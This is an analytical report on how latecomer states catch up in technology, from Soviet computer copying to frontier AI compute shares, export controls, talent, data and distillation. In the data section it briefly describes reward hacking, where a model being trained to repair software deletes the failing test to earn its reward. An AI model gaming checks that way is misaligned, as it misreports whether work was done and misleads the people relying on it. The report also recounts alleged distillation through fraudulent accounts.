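The first two rows use Goodman's dates. The M-220 and the Philco were both early transistor computers but not matching models, so the lag between them is approximate. The figures for Ryad come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which added about four years to the lag to account for quantity, quality and value for money, bringing the practical lag to eleven or twelve years.

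Copying may have stopped the lag from growing, at least between the two Ryad generations, but the lag did not shrink. This is what the learning equation predicts for a follower that only learns. IBM had already released the System/370 when the first Ryad machines reached customers. The CIA expected the lag to widen during the 1980s.

The CIA blamed production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, secrecy between institutes, and managers who gained little by taking risks. A factory in Yerevan shows how much the surrounding economy mattered. A Japanese company built it to make a type of computer memory and handed it over with full documentation in December 1976, the same year the company itself stopped making that type of memory. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first eighteen months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of its capacity. The equipment worked,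 but the quality of the Soviet metals was too poor.

Japanese computer firms also adopted IBM's architecture, and Goodman considered them the most successful imitators, so copying alone does not explain the Soviet failure. Japanese firms were trying to win IBM's customers, while a Soviet factory could meet its quota with machines that customers disliked, a difference Abramovitz would have called social capability.

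### Has copying become harder?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons are much harder to imitate than those of a century ago. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a small fault in one can disable the others. An imitator therefore needs advanced laboratories, specialised machine tools and experienced staff before it can use stolen plans. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, learned through practice and impossible to write down fully. It is spread across thousands of engineers, so hiring a few provides only a fraction of it.

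The United States has had trouble reproducing a material it once made for its own nuclear warheads. When it needed more, it found few records and almost none of the original staff. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli tested the argument on two rising powers. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, making every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shots hit, compared with 2.45% of British shots.

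China had far more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers stole about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for stealth aircraft, and it obtained the wreck of an earlier American stealth plane. From 2010 to 2015, it spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, with weaker engines and a shape easier to detect from the sides and rear.

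The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, roughly as long as the F-22. Ryad took as long as the System/360, and Holloway thought the Soviet bomb took almost as long as the American one. By copying, these followers learned what would work but saved little time overall, and a follower that takes as long as the leader did will finish as far behind as it started.

Two cases cannot establish a trend, and the comparison may be too strict, because China does not need a perfect F-22 to threaten American forces. Gilli and Gilli also accept that some cheaper weapons, such as missiles, are less complex. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the argument in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the journal that had published it. Later evidence is mixed. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign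 technology, and cites a Pentagon report that put China at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies. But it also lists the difficulty of copying among the limits of this strategy.

A stolen file of an AI model's weights works on any suitable computer, whereas someone who steals the plans of a jet still has to build it. But Goodman's distinction between a product and the know-how to make it still applies, because someone who has the file does not learn from it how to train the next model.

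### Money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that whether a state adopts a major military innovation introduced elsewhere depends on how much money it requires and how much the state must change its organisation, according to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies. A state that cannot afford an innovation may look for an alternative, such as an alliance. Fewer states adopt innovations that would force them to change how they recruit, train and fight.

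The theory helps explain the two Soviet cases. The bomb was enormously expensive, but the command economy was already good at concentrating resources on a single project. Making useful computers required reliable suppliers, service for customers and a freer flow of information, which were much harder for the Soviet system to provide.

Horowitz also applied the theory to terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing, which costs little but requires organisational change. Of the 233 groups in the data, 41 adopted the tactic, and younger groups were more likely to do so. Horowitz took this as evidence that older organisations are less flexible.

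Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that the measure of age was misleading because it counted the years from a group's founding to 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before. Eighteen of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and may have formed with suicide bombing in mind. Groups that did not adopt the tactic may not have wanted to, so their failure to adopt it does not prove they were unable to. When Gilli and Gilli controlled for this using the number of armoured vehicles in the enemy's army, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that armoured vehicles are a poor guide to a group's incentives, because most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations. The dispute weakens this test, but Gilli and Gilli agree that organisation affects the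 spread of military innovations in general.

### The missing failures

Korean steel, Samsung and the Soviet bomb are famous because they succeeded. Historians write much less about steel mills that closed and chip companies that never made a competitive product. We therefore can't estimate a latecomer's chances from the three successes among these four cases. A fair test would start before anyone knew the results, list every government making a serious attempt in an industry, and follow them all.

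Horowitz's data come closer to this because they include groups that never adopted the innovation, but they concern terrorist tactics and do not separate failure from lack of interest. Goodman's history of computing allows a rough count for an industry. Britain, West Germany, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union had built electronic computers by the early 1950s, and a dozen other countries soon followed. By the mid-1960s the United States had an overwhelming lead over all seventeen. Some of them never tried to lead the world, but the history does show that building computers early, even within two years of the leader, was not enough to keep up.

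## Compute: what a latecomer needs and can get

The Yerevan memory factory lacked good metals. For a government that wants frontier AI today, the missing input is most likely compute. Compute is also the easiest input to count, so it gives a fairly clear idea of how far a latecomer has to go.

### What the leaders spend

Engineers count training compute in operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers usually keep these figures secret, so larger runs have probably happened since.

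The cost of training Grok 4 can be roughly estimated from the speed of the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a large run achieves 40% of that, Grok 4 needed about 350 million chip-hours, or 145 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $700 million. A latecomer renting Nvidia's newer B300 chips today would pay about $1 billion for the same run. A B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, but it cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to a price index in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

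The leaders have advanced since Grok 4. Epoch AI (2026) found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year. Woodward and Rogoyski put annual cost growth between twofold and 3.5-fold. At those rates, sixteen months of growth would raise Grok 4's $700 million to between $1.8 billion and $3.7 billion by November 2026. This range is an extrapolation, and no developer has published a training cost within it.

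A developer also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and customers. BCG (2026), a consultancy, reports that capital spending by the top American technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026. The Chinese figure for 2025 was $63 billion. Some of this money goes on things other than AI, but government programmes are still far smaller. A middle power's disclosed AI programme is typically worth at most $300 million, which the American companies would spend in a little over three hours at $800 billion a year. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, equal to less than two weeks of the American companies' spending at that rate.

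| | Latest level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4, 2025) | 5× |
| Cost of a frontier training run | $1.8–3.7 billion (extrapolated to November 2026) | 2–3.5× |
| Largest single data centre | about 1.1 million H100s, close to a gigawatt of power | 3.3× |
| Capital spending of top American technology companies | over $800 billion (expected for 2026) | 2× |

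A government with a fixed budget cannot keep up with the largest training runs just because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023. If the largest training runs use five times as much computing power each year, a developer must spend about 3.4 times as much each year (5 ÷ 1.49) to match them.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world has the other 18%. The American share is still rising. Yam News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported in October 2026 that it was 78% for the first half of the year. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many of them are slower models.

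Other estimates differ somewhat. Abecassis and colleagues gave the United States 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5% in November 2025. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at nine to one, while Epoch AI's shares imply about seven to one. Smuggling makes the Chinese total hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, but the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

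Those numbers imply that all of China had compute equal to about two million H100s. OpenAI's data centres alone have the equivalent of about 1.7 million, which Epoch AI estimated from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed.

The gap is just as visible at a single site, such as the data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity from satellite images. It uses the number of cooling units to calculate how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the computers can draw, and uses estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips are inside. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's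 largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power.

The method is imprecise, so Horinger could have anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger is only one site, but Cottier and Bye found just two others in China that probably match or slightly exceed it. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and all of them together would have only about three-fifths of Colossus 2's capacity.

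According to Epoch AI, Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest site in August 2024, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since. That puts Horinger about 27 months behind the largest site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028. American sites passed that size by February 2025, so the lag would grow to about three years.

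### From less compute to a lag in years

A simple formula converts a shortage of compute into a lag, though its results depend on the growth rates that go into it. "Effective compute" means raw computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose the leader has C now and its effective compute grows by a factor g each year. Then w years ago it had C/gʷ. A follower with equally good algorithms and 1/k of the leader's compute has C/k. Its lag is the w for which the two are equal:

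C/gʷ = C/k, so gʷ = k and w = ln k / ln g

For hardware alone, a reasonable value of g is 2.5. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Algorithms add a 2.8-fold gain each year, based on the estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If leader and follower share the algorithmic progress, g is 2.5 × 2.8, or about 7.1.

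| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag, hardware alone | Lag, with shared algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 21 months | 10 months |
| 1/14 | 35 months | 16 months |
| 1/100 | 60 months | 28 months |

A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute is thus between 10 and 21 months behind. As in the learning equation, the lag is shorter when the leader improves faster, even though the follower still has only a fifth of the compute.

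The lags are shorter if compute grows faster. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the lags for k = 5 are 16 and nine months, and at the fivefold growth rate of training compute, they are 12 and seven. The eight-month figure for algorithmic progress is also uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a range of five to 14 months. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, that range gives a second lag of seven and a half to 13 months.

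Because the formula uses logarithms, a country with very little compute is less far behind than its share suggests. If the follower has the same algorithms, a twentyfold cut in its compute, from a fifth to a hundredth, adds about a year and a half to its lag. For the same reason, a follower that spends enough to double its compute gets only about four months closer to the leader.

The follower must also keep buying compute. If a country acquired a fifth of the leader's compute and then stopped, it would have less than a twelfth of the leader's compute after one year and about a thirty-first after two. By then its lag would have grown from ten months to 21, even if it received every new algorithm immediately.

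In practice the follower would not receive the algorithms immediately. If they arrived six months late, its effective compute would be smaller by a further factor of 1.7 and its lag would be 13 months instead of ten.

The estimate also assumes that both sides divide their compute the same way. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and the leading developers use a lot of theirs to serve customers. A follower with few customers can concentrate on training. If it put three-fifths of its compute into training and the leader only one-fifth, the fivefold disadvantage would shrink to 1.7-fold and the lag to about three months. But the follower would give up revenue that could pay for its next set of chips. Parrack argues that a compute advantage will matter more as AI improves, because a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.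 That would raise the leader's own g.

Compute is only one of the inputs. Given America's seven-to-one compute advantage over China, the formula gives a lag of 12 months if algorithms are shared and 25 if they are not. The measured lag is shorter, about seven months on average, which suggests that Chinese developers partly make up for the shortage in other ways.

### Why better algorithms also help the leader

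Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why more efficient algorithms need not make the leaders' spending pointless. Greater efficiency has an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every developer, including the richest, do more with the compute it already has.

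Suppose a useful capability requires 40 units of effective compute. The leader has 100 units and the follower 20, so only the leader has the capability. Then a new algorithm doubles everyone's efficiency. The follower now has 40 units and gains the capability, but it still has only a fifth of the leader's effective compute. The leader now has 200 units and may be able to do something nobody could do before.

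A government that only wants to translate official documents can stop at 40 units, but in a contest such as cyber defence, its opponent's 200 units matter too. Pilz and colleagues concluded that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that these capabilities will later become widely available. The delay gives governments some time to prepare defences.

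The calculation above assumes that an algorithm helps large and small developers equally, which may overstate the benefit to small ones. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. Progress for small models was therefore much slower than people had assumed.

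If this continues, better algorithms could widen the gap. Suppose a new method triples the leader's efficiency but only doubles that of a follower with a fifth of its compute. The leader's effective compute then rises from 5 to 7.5 times the follower's. But the transformer was exceptional, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many other innovations helped about equally at every size they tested.

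Measurements of the cost of reaching a fixed test score show much faster progress, in some cases more than tenfold a year. They are more directly relevant to a follower, which is trying to reach a level that someone else has already reached. But they also include gains from training on the outputs of stronger models, which a frontier developer cannot do because no one is ahead of it.

### What DeepSeek's published costs covered

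The best-known evidence that frontier AI might be cheap comes from DeepSeek. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours it used by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took nearly all of those hours, while teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia gave slower chip-to-chip connections to comply with the export rules of the time.

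The report stated that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. It covered only the final run, which a developer can carry out so cheaply only after learning what works.

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000 for R1, its first widely used reasoning model. This covered 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning and related work, including a preliminary version called R1-Zero. It excluded the cost of V3, the finished model that the researchers started from. A state repeating the work from scratch would need at least the combined cost of V3 and R1, about $5.9 million, plus everything that both figures omitted.

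DeepSeek's description of V3 also implies that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/150 of Grok 4's total. V3 was efficient for its quality and showed that a team with a couple of thousand chips could build a very useful model. But its low cost is not evidence that a few million dollars would pay for a training run as large as the leaders'.

### Who can buy the chips

A government with enough money to buy advanced AI chips still needs permission from the United States. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Because the designs and the factories' equipment depend on American technology, American export rules apply even to chips that never enter the United States.

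In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. That May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. A government planning a data centre in the meantime could not be sure which rules would apply when its chips were ready.

The November rule closed a gap in the controls on China. Chinese companies could not freely import the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in other countries. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

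*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the licensing rule. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 cluster would score almost three times as much. Operators can't avoid the rule by dividing the work among linked data centres, and those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

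The same rule affects countries that are not its main target. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that dealers there will send the chips on to China. Trade data give some grounds for this fear. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. But qualifying American companies are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

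Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told reporters that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if the rule cuts off all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. If each new Kimi were still as far behind the leader at release as it is now, a 12-month interval would add three months to the average lag, because the latest Kimi would be six months old on average instead of three. A total loss of access is the worst case, since Moonshot's suppliers can apply for licences.

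### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

China's alternative is to make its own chips. The government has given Huawei a protected market by requiring state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. According to BCG, large Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance have also been unable to deploy high-end American chips, even when Washington allowed the exports. China's shortage of compute is thus partly its own choice, made in the hope that guaranteed customers will help Huawei improve faster. Those customers also give Huawei a way to survive while its chips are inferior, which is one of the conditions for overtaking.

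Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply the processor with data quickly enough, and export controls limit China's access to this memory. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei that year and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, a 99-fold difference overall. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

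Huawei hopes to escape this by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip with that design will not arrive until 2030. These are forecasts, and Chinese memory makers may improve faster than Epoch AI expects. Huawei's position suggests that other latecomers would need a long time to build a domestic chip industry, since China has been working on one for years with far more money and engineers than any middle power has.

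### Hosting chips and controlling them

The Gulf states have money and energy, and they have bargained for access. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At Cottier and Bye's conversion rate of 2.5 H100s per chip, each full allocation equals about 87,500 H100s. Two countries with small populations could therefore each have slightly more compute than Horinger, one of China's largest sites, and about a thirteenth as much as Colossus 2.

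Much of the campus will serve American companies. Under the plan OpenAI announced for the campus's first gigawatt, G42 would build the data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The United Arab Emirates would gain jobs, income and perhaps favourable access to models, but the operators would decide which programs run on the chips.

National totals often hide the difference between activities on a country's territory and those of firms with headquarters there. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the two. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam's territory hosts four positions, and its firms hold one. Liu and Turobov add that neither location nor headquarters gives a government control by itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at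 the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States.

A government that wants to train a sovereign model therefore has to ask who owns the chips, who can run programs on them and whose permission it needs for the next delivery. If an American cloud company owns the data centre, the host government can rent time like any other customer. It can also reserve some capacity in the original contract, as a condition for providing land and electricity. Hosting also carries a security risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm a rival.

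In a crisis, the host could seize the building. It would then have working chips but no reliable source of spare parts, software updates or replacements. If the seized chips equalled a fifth of the leader's compute on the first day, they would equal less than a twelfth a year later.

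## Talent, data and distillation: how know-how reaches followers

A country with enough chips still has to know how to train a good model with them. The leading companies learned this through years of expensive experiments, and they keep many of the details secret. Their know-how still spreads through several channels.

| Channel | What it carries | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who change employer or country | Practical judgement, including knowledge of what failed | Employers, through pay and contracts; governments, through visas |
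| Papers and technical reports | Methods, and proof that something is possible | The developer, by not publishing |
| Training tasks made by experts | Skills that public text teaches poorly | The companies that pay for the tasks and those that sell them |
| Records of use | What customers want and where models fail | Whoever serves the customers |
| A model's outputs | Worked solutions and judgements of quality | The developer and anyone who resells access |

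Published weights are a further channel, which a developer can open once and nobody can close afterwards.

### People

Building a model near the frontier takes fewer researchers than its cost suggests. DeepSeek's core team was small and mostly trained in China. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, studied the roughly 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek also relied on people who did not sign the papers.

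Few other countries could recruit such a team at home. Kyle Chan, a policy researcher, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Even China loses many of its best researchers. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025.

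Pay is one reason researchers stay at American labs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, while one at DeepSeek earns between $100,000 and $200,000. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salary is still about twice as high. Senior researchers can earn far more.

A middle power could match the junior salaries. Two hundred researchers at $350,000 each would cost $70 million a year, which is 2% to 4% of the estimated cost of one frontier training run in late 2026. But it is nearly a quarter of the $300 million budget of a typical national AI programme, which also has to cover chips.

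Researchers also want enough compute to test their ideas. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, describes visiting Moonshot's researchers in 2026. They were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines. Giving 200 researchers 2,000 H100s each would take 400,000 chips, about five times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The number came from a joke, but it suggests why a high salary alone may not bring a good researcher home.

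American visa rules give middle powers a chance to recruit AI researchers. In September 2025 the American government put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. It later exempted many foreigners already in the country, including students who move into a job, so the fee mainly affects people hired from abroad. A country that admits researchers quickly can compete for them. Some researchers have already moved from OpenAI to France's Mistral, and each brings experience that the new employer would otherwise have to gain through failed experiments.

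### What papers leave out

Much of this experience is tacit knowledge, the kind that makes fighter jets hard to copy. Suppose a model's errors suddenly increase three weeks into a training run. The cause could be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a setting that makes weight adjustments too large. An engineer who has seen all three may recognise the cause within an hour, but a team that has only read about training may have to test each possibility while the chips stand idle. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day.

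Papers are still very useful to followers, partly because they prove that something can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute.

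Ideas also travel from universities to companies and from followers to leaders. One of Kimi K3's designs builds on a method from late 2024 that academics did much to develop. Moonshot, K3's developer, says this and other changes made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. Moonshot publishes its designs, so American companies can use them too. Open research therefore helps a follower less than it would if knowledge flowed only from leaders to followers.

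The amount of compute followers use for experiments is a rough measure of how much they still have to learn for themselves. A company that could copy the leaders would need few experiments and could use most of its research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI examined figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, disclosed before going public. Both used most of their research compute for work other than final runs. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs, as one would expect of a company learning from the leaders, but Zhipu did not. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, but the figures suggest that followers still have to run their own experiments even when they can read the leaders' papers.

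### Data

Any developer can collect public web text, so a latecomer can start pretraining with much of the same text as everyone else. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away copies of billions of web pages, and several developers have published cleaned collections.

The training material for newer skills is harder to get. Much of it takes the form of reinforcement-learning environments, each with a task, the tools a model may use and a way to check the result. To teach a model to repair software, for example, a developer needs many programs with known faults and tests that pass only when the fault is gone. If the model can edit the tests, it may learn to earn the reward by deleting the one that fails, which researchers call reward hacking. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the American AI company Zyphra, argues that the real difficulty for developers is making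 environments varied and hard to cheat.

Some tasks also need experts, so companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay mathematicians, doctors and financiers to solve problems and write down their reasoning, then sell the results to AI developers. Lambert puts Anthropic's data budget in the billions of dollars and describes China's data industry as emerging but far behind.

A middle power with good universities has the experts but lacks the money and organisations to turn their knowledge into thousands of reliable tasks. A government could pay for tasks in a few fields where it is unusually strong, such as medicine or shipbuilding, but a frontier model has to be good at far more than those fields.

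AI companies learn from usage records what people ask for, where the model goes wrong and how users correct it. Companies with many customers collect more of these records, within the limits of their privacy promises, so a follower with few customers learns less about its model's mistakes.

Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that these conversation records are valuable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its own model partly to gather developers' conversations that it could use to train better models.

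### How far local-language data helps

A model needs text in the local language to write natural Icelandic or apply Korean law, and a state may own court records, broadcasts and archives that foreign developers cannot use. Many governments hope such text will give them an advantage, but writing software and proving theorems depend much less on the user's language.

Developers can also move skills between languages by translation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review includes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and compiled 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers also used OpenAI models to make training material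 in languages other than Chinese.

A foreign developer can produce usable training material in a language even if it has little original text in that language. Local data will probably do much more to help a latecomer serve its own citizens than to help it reach the frontier. A government could also trade exclusive archives for better access to a leading model.

### What a student model learns from a teacher

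Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Leading companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next word. To complete "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 95%, Sydney 4% and everything else 1%. The student learns all of these probabilities, so it also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Paris. A customer of a closed model usually sees only "Canberra". Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese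 LLMs?* that training on such answers is really training on synthetic data, meaning data made by a model.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses for a teacher.

- It can write new examples for the student to learn from.
- It can supply step-by-step reasoning, which contains more information than a final answer.
- It can remove errors and duplicates from existing data.
- It can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is especially useful for work that a simple program cannot check.

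A follower can also reuse a good answer many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model needs to solve a difficult problem only once, and a Chinese team can then keep the solution and train on it. The expensive computing takes place on the American company's chips.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) found that training a small open model on the reasoning of commercial models greatly improved its results on easy mathematics problems but added little on hard ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the small model's score rose from under 1% to 3% when it trained on questions and answers alone, and to between 52% and 55% when it also trained on the reasoning of one of three commercial models. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, questions and answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and adding the reasoning raised it only to between 12% and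 16%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so a company that shows customers only summaries makes distillation less useful but doesn't prevent it.

### Why the student tends to stop short

A small student model cannot hold all the knowledge of a large teacher model. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, using AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

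| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is less than five points behind its teacher on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA. The smallest student scores 84% on MATH but only a little above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. Publishing only the MATH results would make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

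A better teacher model does not always produce a better student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) discusses the "capacity gap", in which a student learns less from a very large teacher than from a medium-sized one because it cannot match the larger model's outputs. To benefit fully from the best teacher, a follower therefore needs enough compute to train a large student.

Reinforcement learning limits distillation in another way. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they contain different mistakes. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and the follower has to generate them on its own chips. A teacher's examples can give the student a better start, but DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason without them.

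Distillation also takes time. Suppose a leader finishes a model at the start of January and begins selling access in March. The follower spends March collecting the model's answers and April to June training on them. Its own model comes out in July, six months after the leader first had the capability, and by then the leader may be testing the next one. A leader can lengthen this delay by withholding its best model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public.

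Despite these limits, a student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had trained it well on Opus's outputs. A follower that adds good reinforcement learning could also surpass the model it learned from. But to pass the leader, it would have to beat whatever model the leader has by then.

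### The allegations of 2026

American developers and officials made a series of accusations about distillation during 2026. On 12 February, Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told American lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission.

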